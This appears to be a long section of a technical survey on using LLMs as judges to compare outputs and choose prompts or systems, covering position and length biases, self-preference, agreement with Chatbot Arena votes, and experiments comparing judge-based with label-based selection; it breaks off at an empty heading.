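The usual remedy for position bias is to show the judge each pair in both orders, count a win only when the same output wins both times, and treat everything else as a tie. This doubles the number of judge calls and leaves some comparisons undecided. On SAGE's hard set, Gemini 2.5 Pro would leave at least 25% of pairs undecided and GPT-5 Chat at least 44%. With a selection set of ten tasks, GPT-5 Chat might give a usable verdict on only five or six. The remedy doesn't affect biases towards length or style.

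Allowing or encouraging ties can reduce false preferences, but it can also hide real differences. On the 204 comparisons in which one answer was labelled better, Usami and colleagues' strict prompt cut Qwen2.5 32B's wrong choices from 35 to 16. It also cut correct choices from 168 to 120 and raised ties from 1 to 67. For the other judge, Qwen3.6 35B, the strict prompt increased both ties and wrong choices.

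In a controlled test of Qwen2.5 32B on ten constructed tasks, the strict prompt cut false preferences between equally good answers from 26% to zero. But it also cut the judge's success at detecting a difference of one requirement from 94% to 50%.

If these rates held in the running example and every miss was a tie, the two prompts would need about the same number of tasks to choose A reliably, because the strict prompt removes noise and useful verdicts in similar proportions. The strict prompt's advantage would be protection against bias, since it would produce no false preferences. Under the neutral prompt, B would come out ahead if it received more than about 62% of the false preferences.

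Taking a majority vote over several runs reduces the randomness in a judge's verdicts. In Yagubyan's data, a single verdict matched the majority of 50 runs 87% of the time. Reaching 90% took 3 runs on average, and reaching 95% took 11. For the 15 least stable questions, reaching 90% took 15 runs, and even 50 weren't enough for 95%. A developer who can't do that many runs has to leave those questions undecided or accept an unstable verdict.

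A majority vote over repeated runs gives the judge's usual answer, which may be wrong. If a judge picks the worse output 60% of the time, a majority of 11 independent runs will pick it about 75% of the time. New tasks are usually a better use of judge calls than repeats, unless tasks are scarce or running the candidates is expensive.

**Rubrics and reasoning.** Feng, Wang and colleagues suspected that judges apply different standards to different pairs of answers to the same question. They had each judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair. This reduced instability by 16% and violations by 11%, a modest improvement. Increasing the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, also helped a little. Asking for a verdict without an explanation made most judges less stable, although a few strong ones remained stable on the hard set.

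Panels of three judges helped less on the hard set, where judges were less stable, than on the easy set. A panel of strong judges had only 2% lower instability than its best member on the hard set, compared with 7% on the easy set. For a panel of weaker judges, the reductions were 4% and 13%. Debates between several copies of one model often increased instability. For Qwen3 4B, debate raised it from 39% to 65% on the hard set.

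Hu, Zhang and colleagues remove cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, from the combined verdicts of several judges. They find the ranking that contradicts as few verdicts as possible and discard the verdicts that don't fit it. They used three small judges to pick the best of ten answers by Qwen2 72B. Discarding contradictory verdicts raised the average score on five benchmarks from 54.9 to 57.0. With Qwen2 72B as the only judge, the score rose from 53.1 to 55.0, while fitting a Bradley–Terry model gave 53.9. Their proof that the method recovers the true ranking assumes that the judges err independently and less than half the time, and the method would not remove a bias that all the judges share.

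### Whether consistency predicts accuracy

Judges that score higher on some kinds of consistency also tend to be more accurate. Feng, Wang and colleagues compared the 13 models' SAGE scores with their error rates on 599 questions with known preferences. The rank correlation with error rate was 0.89 for instability and 0.88 for violations. In the figures Norman and colleagues report for 17 judges on JudgeBench, accuracy (measured by kappa) has a rank correlation of 0.89 with stability under order swaps, but only 0.37 with agreement on repeated runs.

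If one of two answers is correct and a judge's verdict changes when their order is swapped, at least one of its two verdicts must be wrong. GPT-4o mini changed its verdict on 38% of JudgeBench pairs, so at least 19% of its verdicts were wrong. Repeating the same question in the same order can't reveal a bias that acts the same way every time. Swapping the order is therefore a good way to reject weak judges, but a judge that passes can still have other biases.

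Consistency is a weaker guide to whether a particular answer is right. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 several versions of the same finance questions, for example with the options reordered or the wording changed. Highly consistent answers were wrong 6% of the time, compared with 34% for the rest. But because most answers were highly consistent, they still accounted for 60% of all errors.

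*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) also found that a model's agreement with itself only weakly predicts correctness, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. The study's most consistent frontier model agreed strongly with itself on 77% of its results on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but 48% of those consistent results were wrong. Both studies tested models answering questions, not judging outputs, so they are indirect evidence about judges.

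*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested LLM judges on 300 responses that a small GPT-2 model wrote to 100 questions on facts, instructions, maths, reasoning and writing. Nine people scored each response from 0 to 100, and two open models scored it three times with a fixed rubric.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
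| Correlation with average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average excess over human score | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

Llama repeated its verdicts more often but was less accurate on every measure. The human raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.967 on average, so disagreement among them can't explain the low correlations. For choosing between candidates, the weak correlations matter more than the generous scores.

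The judges' agreement with human scores also varied by subject. Llama's correlation was 0.59 on factual questions and 0.03 on maths, where Qwen's was 0.51. The two judges' scores correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.53, than with the human scores, so a developer who checked one judge against the other would have overestimated both. Both judges are small, older models that scored responses one at a time, so these results are weak evidence of how well a frontier judge compares pairs.

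## Comparisons of judges' rankings with human votes

A perfectly consistent judge may still prefer the wrong system, so researchers compare judges' verdicts with people's votes on the same outputs. The most detailed recent comparison is *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Sangdo Han and Moonsoo Kim, November 2026).

### Five judges and 4,000 votes

On the website Chatbot Arena, a user enters a request, reads answers from two anonymous systems and votes for the better one. Han and Kim took 4,000 of these contests from 2025, covering nine systems in 33 pairings. The user had picked a winner in every contest. Five judges compared each pair of answers in both orders. A system won if the judge chose its answer both times, and otherwise the contest counted as a tie.

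Kappa measures how well a judge's verdicts match the votes battle by battle. Kendall's tau compares the ranking of the nine systems from those verdicts with the ranking from the votes. It is the share of system pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so identical rankings score 1 and a random ranking averages 0.

| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Tau with human ranking | Pairs in the opposite order, out of 36 | Same verdict in both orders |
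|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | 89.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | 87.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | 83.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | 78.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | 85.8% |

Before collecting verdicts, Han and Kim predicted that agreement on single battles would be low but that the median tau would exceed 0.8. Agreement was low, with a median kappa of 0.22, but the median tau was only 0.67. The choice of judge made a large difference. One judge, Luna, put 15 of the 36 pairs in the opposite order from the voters, while a random ranking would average 18.

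The kappas understate the judges' agreement with voters because voters always chose a side, so every tie by a judge counts as a disagreement. Assuming votes were evenly split between the left and right answers, Flash-Lite agreed with about 70% of voters when it picked a winner, and Luna with about 54%.

Opus was the least affected by order but agreed with voters less than Haiku, a smaller and older model. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, but they didn't test this. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result.

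### What a second judge adds

A developer without human labels can repeat a comparison with a judge from another company and trust the result if the two judges agree. Han and Kim tested this with the three cheaper judges on the 23 pairs of systems where voters had a statistically clear preference.

| Source of the conclusion | Pairs with a conclusion | Conclusions that matched the voters |
|---|---|---|
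| Haiku alone | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite alone | 23 | 22 |
| Luna alone | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

On average, requiring agreement raised the share of correct conclusions from 80% to 90%. All of that gain came from rejecting Luna's mistakes. Haiku and Flash-Lite made the same single error, so checking one against the other did not catch it. A developer who began with Luna would benefit from adding Haiku, but one who began with Haiku and added Luna would lose 15 conclusions and be no more accurate on the remaining eight.

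Without human votes, the developer can't tell which of these situations they are in. Agreement between two good judges looks the same as agreement between a good judge and a bad one. Frequent disagreement shows that at least one judge is unreliable, but it doesn't show which one.

A majority vote of all five judges did no better than the best single judges. Its tau was 0.78, and it matched the voters on 20 of the 21 pairs for which it reached a conclusion. Han and Kim cite a similar result from a 2026 study by Kohli, who found that judges on a panel made strongly correlated errors and that the best single judge matched or beat the panel.

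### Why some judges never converged

Han and Kim also asked how many verdicts a judge needs. They took the 23 pairs in which voters favoured one system by at least 60% to 40%, and repeatedly drew samples of 25, 50 or 100 battles. They counted a judge as having converged on a pair if, at one or more of these sizes, at least 95% of its samples favoured the system that voters preferred.

Haiku and Flash-Lite converged with 25 verdicts on 22 of the 23 pairs. Human votes were noisier, and 8 pairs needed 50 or more votes to converge. Sonnet did not converge on 6 pairs, Opus on 8 and Luna on 16.

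A judge can need fewer verdicts than people to identify the system that voters prefer, or it can fail completely. If voters prefer one system 60% of the time, it takes about 65 votes for a 95% chance that the majority favours it. A judge that prefers the same system 75% of the time needs about nine verdicts, and one that prefers it 52% of the time needs about 1,700. If a judge prefers it only 48% of the time, more verdicts make a majority for the wrong system more likely. The last two cases are examples of the lean described in the theory of judges' preferences, and both would appear as non-convergence in a sample of 100.

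Han and Kim measured these preferences by comparing how often each judge favoured each company's systems with how often the voters did. The table gives the difference in percentage points, counting a tie as half a win.

| Judge | Anthropic systems | Google systems | OpenAI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 |
| Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 |
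| Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 |
| Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 |

The voters ranked the three Anthropic systems last and put systems from Google and OpenAI in the top four places. Luna's strong preference for Anthropic systems therefore explains much of its low tau. Haiku and Flash-Lite leaned against Anthropic systems, which exaggerated differences that the voters also saw.

This may be why Haiku and Flash-Lite converged so quickly. They may apply the majority's taste consistently, which would produce larger differences than the votes show, because votes come from many people with different tastes and this pulls win rates towards 50%. Or they may have biases that happened to match the ranking of these nine systems, in which case they could do much worse on another set of candidates.

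### What one vote per battle can settle

Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all picked a winner in 2,351 battles, and in 15.8% of those battles all three disagreed with the voter. If their disagreements were independent, this would happen in 3.5%. The judges may share a bias, but the voter may also have made a choice that most users, and any good judge, would reject. Each battle has only one vote, so the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

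Han and Kim can't separate these explanations, but they have some evidence that noisy votes matter. Across the 23 clear pairs, where the noise in single votes averages out, the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion.

Noisy votes also limit how high kappa can be. If a typical voter agrees with the majority of users 75% of the time, even a judge that always picked the majority's choice would have a kappa of only about 0.5.

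Arena (2026), the company that runs Chatbot Arena, found a similar pattern in *Self-Preference of AI Judges*. According to Han and Kim, twelve models judged 1,460 English battles from 2026 and agreed with each other far more often than with the voters. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter chose it only 60.6% of the time. Collecting several votes on each of those battles would show whether users are divided or mostly reject the judges' choice.

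Votes also measure what users like, which can differ from what is correct. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) instead tested judges on faults planted in the work of agents that research a question and write a report. Each faulty version had one fault in the agent's reasoning, use of tools or final report, and two annotators checked every case. Fourteen judges then scored the original and faulty versions separately. A judge passed if it gave the original a higher score.

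No judge passed more than 55% of cases in any of the three categories. GPT-5.3 Codex had the best result on final reports, at 47.5%. Because a tie counts as a failure, a judge can score below 50% by rating the two versions equal, without preferring the faulty one. Such a judge would mostly add ties to a developer's comparison of two agents, and the developer would need many tasks to detect that one agent makes more mistakes.

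### How errors cancel in a ranking

Haiku's low kappa and high tau are compatible because mistakes on single outputs can cancel when they don't favour either system. Suppose system A gives the better answer in 60% of battles against B. A judge that picks the better answer 65% of the time, whichever system wrote it, prefers A in 53% of battles, so it still ranks A above B.

If the judge instead picks the better answer 60% of the time when A wrote it and 72.5% of the time when B did, its overall accuracy is still 65%, but it prefers A in only 47% of battles. A judge's accuracy on single verdicts therefore doesn't determine how well it ranks systems. Han and Kim cite evidence for this from *JuStRank*, in which Gera and colleagues (2025) compared the system rankings produced by 48 judge configurations with a ranking based on human preferences.

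Rankings can also stay accurate because judges make most of their mistakes on pairs that are close in quality, where mistakes matter least. In a 2026 study of text ranking, Brocai and Becker found that disagreement was concentrated on such pairs.

But a developer choosing between versions of one system is usually interested in small differences. A high rank correlation is weak evidence that a judge can detect them if the benchmark's systems are far apart in quality. If twelve systems fell into four tiers of three, a judge that always ranked the tiers correctly but guessed the order within each tier would have an average tau of 0.82. That is higher than the 0.8 that Han and Kim had predicted, yet the judge would be useless for choosing among the three best systems.

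Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, make this argument about search systems and test how well judges detect small differences. They used human relevance labels to build one perfect ordering of search results and five with deliberate errors. According to the human labels, the differences between all 15 pairs of orderings were statistically significant. Three Gemini judges each put 3 of the 15 pairs in the wrong order on one set of queries and 1 on another. A fourth, much smaller Gemini model did no better than chance.

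When Balog and colleagues added eight real search systems, the three better judges' tau fell from 0.60–0.87 to 0.03–0.14. Adding systems usually makes a high correlation easier to achieve, but seven of the new systems used language models to order the results, and the judges overrated them. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored all seven above the perfect ordering.

That comparison was somewhat unfair to the judges, because the perfect ordering was built from the same human labels used to grade it, so any quirks in the labels would count in the ordering's favour. The judge also made mistakes when comparing real systems, where this problem doesn't arise. It found no significant difference between two systems that scored 0.731 and 0.673 out of 1 on the human labels, and it reported a significant lead for a system that ran on another Gemini model, where the human labels showed none.

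### A favourable benchmark and an unfavourable one

The results of two studies seem to conflict on whether judges can rank systems. *LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) had three judges from different companies score 13 models on the same 100 university exam questions. The rank correlations between the judges were 0.85, 0.89 and 0.90. *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025) compared three judges with 678 people who work in advertising and marketing. Across three judging prompts and three kinds of task, the judges' 27 rank correlations with the human ranking ranged from 0.04 to 0.63, and 16 were at most 0.35.

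The most important difference is that the exam judges graded against an answer key, whereas the marketing judges had to decide which of two campaign ideas was better, and no key exists for that.

The two studies also compared different things. The correlations of 0.85 and above are between judges, and three judges using the same key should largely agree. Zhang, Shen and colleagues also compared individual scores with those of human experts. GPT-4o's average kappa over the 13 models was about 0.90 in each of two rounds, while Doubao 1.5 Thinking Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged between 0.40 and 0.50. All three still ranked the models similarly, as happens when grading errors affect all models alike.

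The marketing models were also much closer together than the exam models. Based on the human votes, the top-ranked marketing model would beat the bottom one only 61% of the time. On the exam questions, the models that Zhang, Shen and colleagues checked against experts scored between 79 and 94 out of 100.

The human ranking in the marketing study is noisy for the same reason. With 11,012 votes spread over 16 models and three kinds of task, each model's win rate for a task rests on about 460 votes and has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. Most head-to-head win rates were between 45% and 55%, so a second panel of marketers probably wouldn't have reproduced the ranking closely either. The low correlations show that a developer couldn't have used these judges to predict the human ranking, but because that ranking is noisy, they don't show that the judges assessed quality poorly.

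Bhat and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't use LLM judges to select or rank models for this work. The marketers' votes also suggest that choosing the wrong model would have done little harm, since they liked the models almost equally. The researchers advise choosing on other grounds, such as cost, speed and control over a brand's voice.

The judge's instructions also affected how well it agreed with people. GPT-4o's correlation with human votes on short marketing insights was 0.17 when the prompt described a creative strategist and 0.52 when it asked for a balance of creativity and craft. A developer can't know in advance which prompt will do better, and needs human votes to pick the better one afterwards.

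### Choosing a system and choosing a response

Some developers use a judge to pick one of several answers to the same prompt, a method called best-of-n. This is harder than choosing a system, because mistakes on different prompts can't cancel out. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that a judge can choose poorly despite a respectable correlation.

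Landesberg had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. The scores had a 0.47 correlation with the dataset's reference scores. When GPT-5 then had to pick the best answer to each prompt, it succeeded 31.6% of the time. Its recovery, meaning its improvement over a random pick as a share of the improvement a perfect choice would achieve, was only 21%.

The overall correlation of 0.47 was misleading because some prompts get better answers than others from every model. A judge whose scores reflect this will correlate with the reference scores even if it can't identify the best answer to a given prompt. In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Within a prompt, the correlation was 0.27. These figures imply that only about 0.06 of the 0.47 comes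 from distinguishing between answers to the same prompt.

Landesberg seems too generous in saying that an overall correlation can be an appropriate check for ranking whole systems, at least when all the candidates answer the same prompts. A hard prompt lowers every candidate's score, so a judge's ability to detect hard prompts doesn't help a developer choose between candidates. The useful check is whether the judge's average scores put systems in the right order, ideally systems as similar to each other as the candidates are.

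Ties caused much of the loss. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave two answers to the same prompt the same score about two thirds of the time. Landesberg tested whether having the same judge compare answers directly would help, using 7,000 pairs of answers.

| Method, choosing between two answers | Ties | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring each answer alone | 59.8% | 21.1% |
| Comparing the two directly | 3.9% | 61.2% |

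When the judge's separate scores were tied but the reference scores were not, direct comparison almost always gave a verdict, and 78.5% of those verdicts were right. The judge could therefore detect differences that its scores didn't reflect. The 61% is somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer. It also can't be compared directly with the first 21%, which is for choosing among four answers.

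Pairwise judging wasn't better in every setting. It did worse than scoring each answer alone when Landesberg compared all pairs among four answers and accounted for the number of tokens each method used.

Including answers that are easy to rank can make a judge look much better than it is. Adding the deliberately bad answers to the main test raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at telling similar answers apart. Developers should test a judge on answers about as close in quality as those it will have to choose between.

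Stronger judges may do considerably better. On a sample of 500 prompts, recovery was 69% for GPT-5.2 and 48% for Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 19% for Llama 3.3 70B. Landesberg took the reference scores as given and collected no new human votes, so these figures measure how well judges reproduce those scores, which may differ from what users would choose.

### Preference for a judge's own family

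Arena reports that judges chose their own responses 70% more often than people chose them. For example, if people preferred a model's answers in 40% of its battles, the model would prefer them in 68%. According to Han and Kim, most of the twelve judges also favoured models from their own family.

A judge from a family of strong models will often prefer that family's answers because they are better, which is easy to mistake for favouritism. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families mixes quality with favouritism. The paper instead compares how much support one family's answers get from a judge in that family and from other judges, so that the quality of the answers is the same for every judge.

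The two methods give different results on Han and Kim's figures. Relative to human votes, Flash-Lite favoured Google systems by 19.3 points more than it favoured other companies' systems. Flash-Lite rated Google systems 15.5 points higher than the voters did, but the other judges also rated them higher, by 4.6 points on average, so Flash-Lite's excess over the other judges was about 11 points. The three Anthropic judges rated Anthropic systems an average of 2.3 points higher than the voters did, while the other two judges rated them 6.8 points higher. Compared with the other judges, the Anthropic judges as a group showed no preference for their own family, though this comparison depends heavily on Luna.

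Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) note that a judge may also prefer its own wrong answer because it can't solve the question, and that it might have accepted the same answer from any model. After they corrected for this, only 51% of the initial findings of self-preference remained statistically significant.

Findings on self-preference also depend on the task. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested four models on revising text to meet instructions that can be checked, and found little or no self-preference. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers of equal quality across 20 models and found that greater capability doesn't reliably protect against the bias. Clear criteria probably reduce self-preference because they leave less to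 subjective judgment.

Self-preference matters most when candidates use different models. If a developer is comparing several prompts or harnesses for one model, the judge's bias toward that model affects all of them and mostly cancels out. Training data can reintroduce the bias. *Preference Leakage* (Li and colleagues, 2026) found that judges favour student models related to them, for instance those trained on data the judge generated. A developer who fine-tunes one candidate on a model's outputs should therefore avoid using that model, or a close relative, as the judge.

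### Length and style

Length and style can differ between versions of the same system, so these biases don't cancel as easily. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, 2026) studied 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions, where researchers had marked which answer they preferred. They estimated how features of an answer changed its chance of being preferred, holding other features constant.

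People showed no significant preference for longer answers. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 30B strongly preferred them, while Skywork Critic 70B, which was trained specifically to judge, showed almost no preference. An instruction meant to counter length bias barely helped, since at least 97% of each judge's verdicts stayed the same.

The judges had other preferences that people shared only weakly. A one-standard-deviation increase in the variety of sources cited raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 points among people and by 5 to 8 points among the four judges. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points among people and by 12.8 points with Skywork. A judge without one bias can therefore be strongly biased in another way, and correcting for length alone would leave the other biases in place. Hou and colleagues used open models, so these effect sizes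 may not apply to the strongest judges.

Formatting can matter as much as length. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) reports on a preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University, whose researchers rewrote answers and checked whether judges changed their choice. GPT-4o reversed its choice in 39.4% of cases when the answers were rewritten as a comprehensive list, and in 36.6% when their length was changed in separate tests. GPT-4o dates from 2024. Some of these reversals may reflect ordinary inconsistency or changes in content introduced by the rewriting.

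Such biases are a particular risk when a developer edits a prompt. An instruction such as "answer in a structured list" can change the form of every output, so a judge biased towards lists will favour the new version across tasks. Before accepting the edit, the developer can apply the same formatting to the old version's answers and have the judge compare the two versions again. If the new version's lead disappears, the judge was probably responding to the format.

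## Experiments that choose from the same candidates both ways

A developer can directly measure how much performance is lost by relying on a judge by using both methods to choose from the same candidates, then testing the two winners on new tasks. Agreement with human votes doesn't measure this loss. Wu and colleagues' work on prompts comes closest to such a test. Studies of whole agent systems usually change the candidates and the selection method at once, so their main results are harder to interpret.

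### How the prompts compete

Wu and colleagues used 16 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the prompts, answered the questions and judged the answers. Each run began with 20 prompts and had 30 rounds of 25 duels. In each duel, the model answered the same question using two different prompts, then judged which answer was better. After rounds 10 and 20, the program dropped the ten weakest prompts and had the model write ten new ones based on the top three, so each run tried 40 prompts in all.

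Twenty prompts form 190 pairs, and 750 duels would give each pair fewer than four. The program therefore concentrates on informative pairs, using a method called Double Thompson Sampling. It counts how often each prompt has beaten each other prompt, and treats the true win probability as uncertain. If prompt i has beaten prompt j W times and lost L times, the program assumes that

probability that i beats j ~ Beta(W + 1, L + 1)

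This distribution is centred near the observed win rate and narrows with more comparisons between the two prompts. The program then picks the next pair in three steps.

1. For each prompt, it counts the opponents that the prompt might still beat. An opponent counts if the observed win rate plus √(1.2 × log t / N) is at least one half, where t is the round and N is the number of duels between the two. Only the prompts with the highest count stay in contention.
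2. It draws a random win probability from the distribution for each of their match-ups, and picks the prompt that wins the most match-ups in that draw.
3. It sets aside the opponents that this prompt already beats with confidence. It draws again for the rest and picks the one with the best drawn chance of winning.

Suppose a prompt has won 15 of 25 duels against a rival. About 84% of random draws put its win probability above one half, and the other 16% favor the rival. The program therefore keeps testing close contests but soon stops testing lopsided ones.

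This requires much less judging than pairing prompts at random. On MS MARCO, Wu and colleagues started with 50 prompts and ran 50 duels a round. The leading prompt after five rounds was about as good as the one that random pairing found after 15.

The method also has a theorem about regret, which is how far the better of the two prompts in a duel falls short of the judge's preferred prompt in the share of opponents beaten. With K prompts and T rounds, total regret grows no faster than K² log T, so the average per round falls towards zero. The theorem guarantees that the program eventually finds the judge's preferred prompt, but whether that prompt is also the most accurate depends on the judge.

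### What labels added

To choose using labels, Wu and colleagues took the same pools of prompts and kept the prompt with the highest accuracy on the half of the data used for development. They tested both winners on the other half and averaged the results over ten runs. The table shows test accuracy on seven of the 16 tasks.

| Task | No added instruction | Judge's choice | Labelled choice | Gain from labels |
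|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 43.4% | 59.8% | 71.2% | 11.4 points |
| Adjective order | 90.0% | 91.0% | 94.8% | 3.8 points |
| Who is lying | 76.6% | 94.2% | 97.9% | 3.7 points |
| Logical deduction, seven objects | 73.9% | 71.1% | 73.3% | 2.2 points |
| Tracking seven objects | 49.9% | 64.1% | 66.2% | 2.1 points |
| Causal judgement | 66.1% | 68.1% | 68.0% | −0.1 points |
| Following directions | 86.9% | 90.0% | 89.0% | −1.0 points |

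Averaged over 15 of the 16 tasks, the labelled choice scored 2.3 points higher than the judge's choice, with a median gap of 1.6 points (both figures are calculated from the paper's tables). On the remaining task, which asks about dates, the gap was at most 3.1 points. The labelled choice scored 91.5% on that task, and the judge's choice must have scored at least 88.4% if Wu and colleagues correctly counted the tasks on which it beat other label-free methods.

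On those 15 tasks, the prompts the judge chose scored about 5 points higher than the bare question, and the prompts chosen using labels scored about 7 points higher. The judge therefore achieved roughly two thirds of the gain without any labels. Even on geometry, its worst task, it chose a prompt that added 16 points.

Labels can't help when the pool has no good candidates. On logical deduction with seven objects, both methods ended slightly below the result with no instruction. Neither method had much to gain on causal judgement, where three other optimizers that used labels throughout their search all finished between 68.0% and 68.3%.

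### How far to trust the gap

Only the final choice differed between the two methods, which makes this a much better comparison than most, but the labelled choice used more data. BIG-Bench Hard has at most 250 questions per task, so each prompt's accuracy came from up to 125 questions. The 750 duels involved 1,500 outputs, or about 38 per prompt. Some of the 2.3 points may therefore reflect noise from the judge's smaller sample rather than its mistakes.

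The judge also affected which prompts were in the pool, because the program rewrote the ones it ranked highest, on the theory that small edits to a good prompt usually produce another good one. If the judge favours a certain style, those edits will produce more prompts in that style, and using labels to choose at the end can only select from the prompts the search produced. A search guided by labels from the start might have found better prompts.

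A larger problem is that the paper reports two sets of results for the judge's choices, and they disagree. Wu and colleagues ran the method with and without rewriting to see whether rewriting helps, again averaging test accuracy over ten runs. The version with rewriting is, by its description, the same procedure as in the main results, but its scores are about 3 points higher on average. On geometry, the judge's choice reached 67.2%, compared with 59.8% in the main table.

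Against these higher scores, the labelled choices would be 0.8 points worse on average across the 16 tasks. The labelled choices came from the pools behind the main table, so this comparison isn't fair. Still, two sets of runs of the same method can differ by more than the average gap between the two ways of choosing. Geometry is the only task on which the labelled choices score several points higher under either set of figures, by 11.4 or 4.0 points.

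In the same experiment, rewriting raised the accuracy of the final prompt by 1.8 points on average, and by about 6 points each on geometry, the puzzles about lying, and tracking seven objects. On average, having better candidate prompts helped almost as much as having labels for the final choice.

### Why the judge failed on geometry

To trace the problem, Wu and colleagues ran the search on a fixed pool of 20 prompts whose accuracy they knew, using either Llama or a simulated perfect judge that always prefers the more accurate prompt. With the perfect judge, the search found the best prompt by the fourth round. With Llama, the chosen prompt ranked about second on tracking seven objects and between second and third on the puzzles about lying. On geometry, it ranked between sixth and eighth however long the search ran. A prompt picked at random would rank between tenth and eleventh on average.

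This probably happened because the judge often could not recognize the correct answer. On geometry problems where two prompts disagreed, Llama picked the correct answer 59% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 87% of the time. At those accuracies, one prompt's real lead over the other shrinks to 18% of its size when Llama judges and 74% when Claude does. Llama would therefore need about 17 times as many duels as Claude to detect the same difference, not counting problems on which both prompts give the same answer. Both accuracy figures are rough because they come from a single pair of prompts.

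Two more experiments support this explanation. When Claude replaced Llama as the judge, with the same number of calls, the search found better prompts, and geometry was among the tasks that improved most. Wu and colleagues also used known labels to decide some of the duels. A prompt won if it alone was right, and each prompt received half a win if both were right or both were wrong. With labels for 30% of the questions, the leading geometry prompt moved up to about third place, and with labels for 50% it came first or second.

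A weak judge doesn't always choose a much worse prompt. Causal judgement was the other task on which Claude helped most, so Llama was evidently a weak judge there too. But the prompt Llama chose was as accurate as the one chosen using labels, because the better prompts hardly differed in accuracy.

A judge can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. In one example from the puzzles about lying, both prompts gave the correct answer, and Llama preferred the reasoning from the prompt that was more accurate overall. It described that reasoning as more concise, but the passage has 40 words and the other has 39. Its explanation is therefore a weak guide to how it decided, and a developer who reads such explanations to check a judge could trust the judge too much.

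### Comparing outputs or scoring them

In the MS MARCO experiment, Wu and colleagues used an LLM judge in two ways to choose from the same 50 prompts. In one, the judge compared outputs in pairs, called duels. In the other, it scored each output from 1 to 5 without seeing the reference answer, and the prompt with the highest average was chosen. Across two judges and four kinds of question, duels led to the better prompt in seven of the eight combinations.

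This agrees with Landesberg's finding that a judge can often tell two answers apart after giving them the same score. The evidence would be stronger if a different model had done the final grading, because Llama 3.3 70B, which graded the winning prompts, also wrote the answers and served as one of the judges. It did see the reference answers when grading.

In a small check of Llama's grades, ten volunteers compared answers to 20 questions on which Llama had given different grades to Wu and colleagues' method and a rival, SPO. On average, 87% of the volunteers preferred the answer with the higher grade. The check left out questions with equal grades, so it doesn't show whether Llama missed differences that people would have noticed.

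A much smaller judge did about as well on these questions. Prompts chosen by Llama 3.1 8B scored within 0.04 points of those chosen by the 70B model on the five-point scale, and scored slightly higher on two of the four kinds of question. The quality of the judge mattered far more on reasoning problems, where the judge had to work out which answer was right.

The number of comparisons a judge makes can matter more than the judge's size. SPO also chooses prompts by a judge's preference, but it compares a new prompt with the current one on only three examples per round. With so few examples, a worse prompt can easily win by luck, whether a judge or a validation score decides. On at least eight of the 16 reasoning tasks, SPO finished with a prompt that did worse than no instruction. On the task of tracking three objects, accuracy fell from 89.0% to 82.6%.

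### Comparing whole optimizers

Most published studies of labels versus preferences compare complete optimizers. In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari had one model compare outputs and give feedback to a second model, which rewrote the prompt. Their method matched or beat optimizers that use labels on six of nine BIG-Bench Hard tasks. This is encouraging for developers without labels, but it doesn't show that the judge chose as well as labels would have, because the method may have done well by writing better prompts.

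In Wu and colleagues' geometry results, the prompt that Llama chose without labels reached 59.8%, while using labels to choose from the same pool gave 71.2%. Comparing Llama's choice only with OPRO's result could misleadingly suggest that a judge is at least as good as labels for geometry. OPRO, an optimizer that shows a model the scores of earlier prompts and asks for better ones, reached 56.9% with labels at every step.

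### A harness chosen without labels

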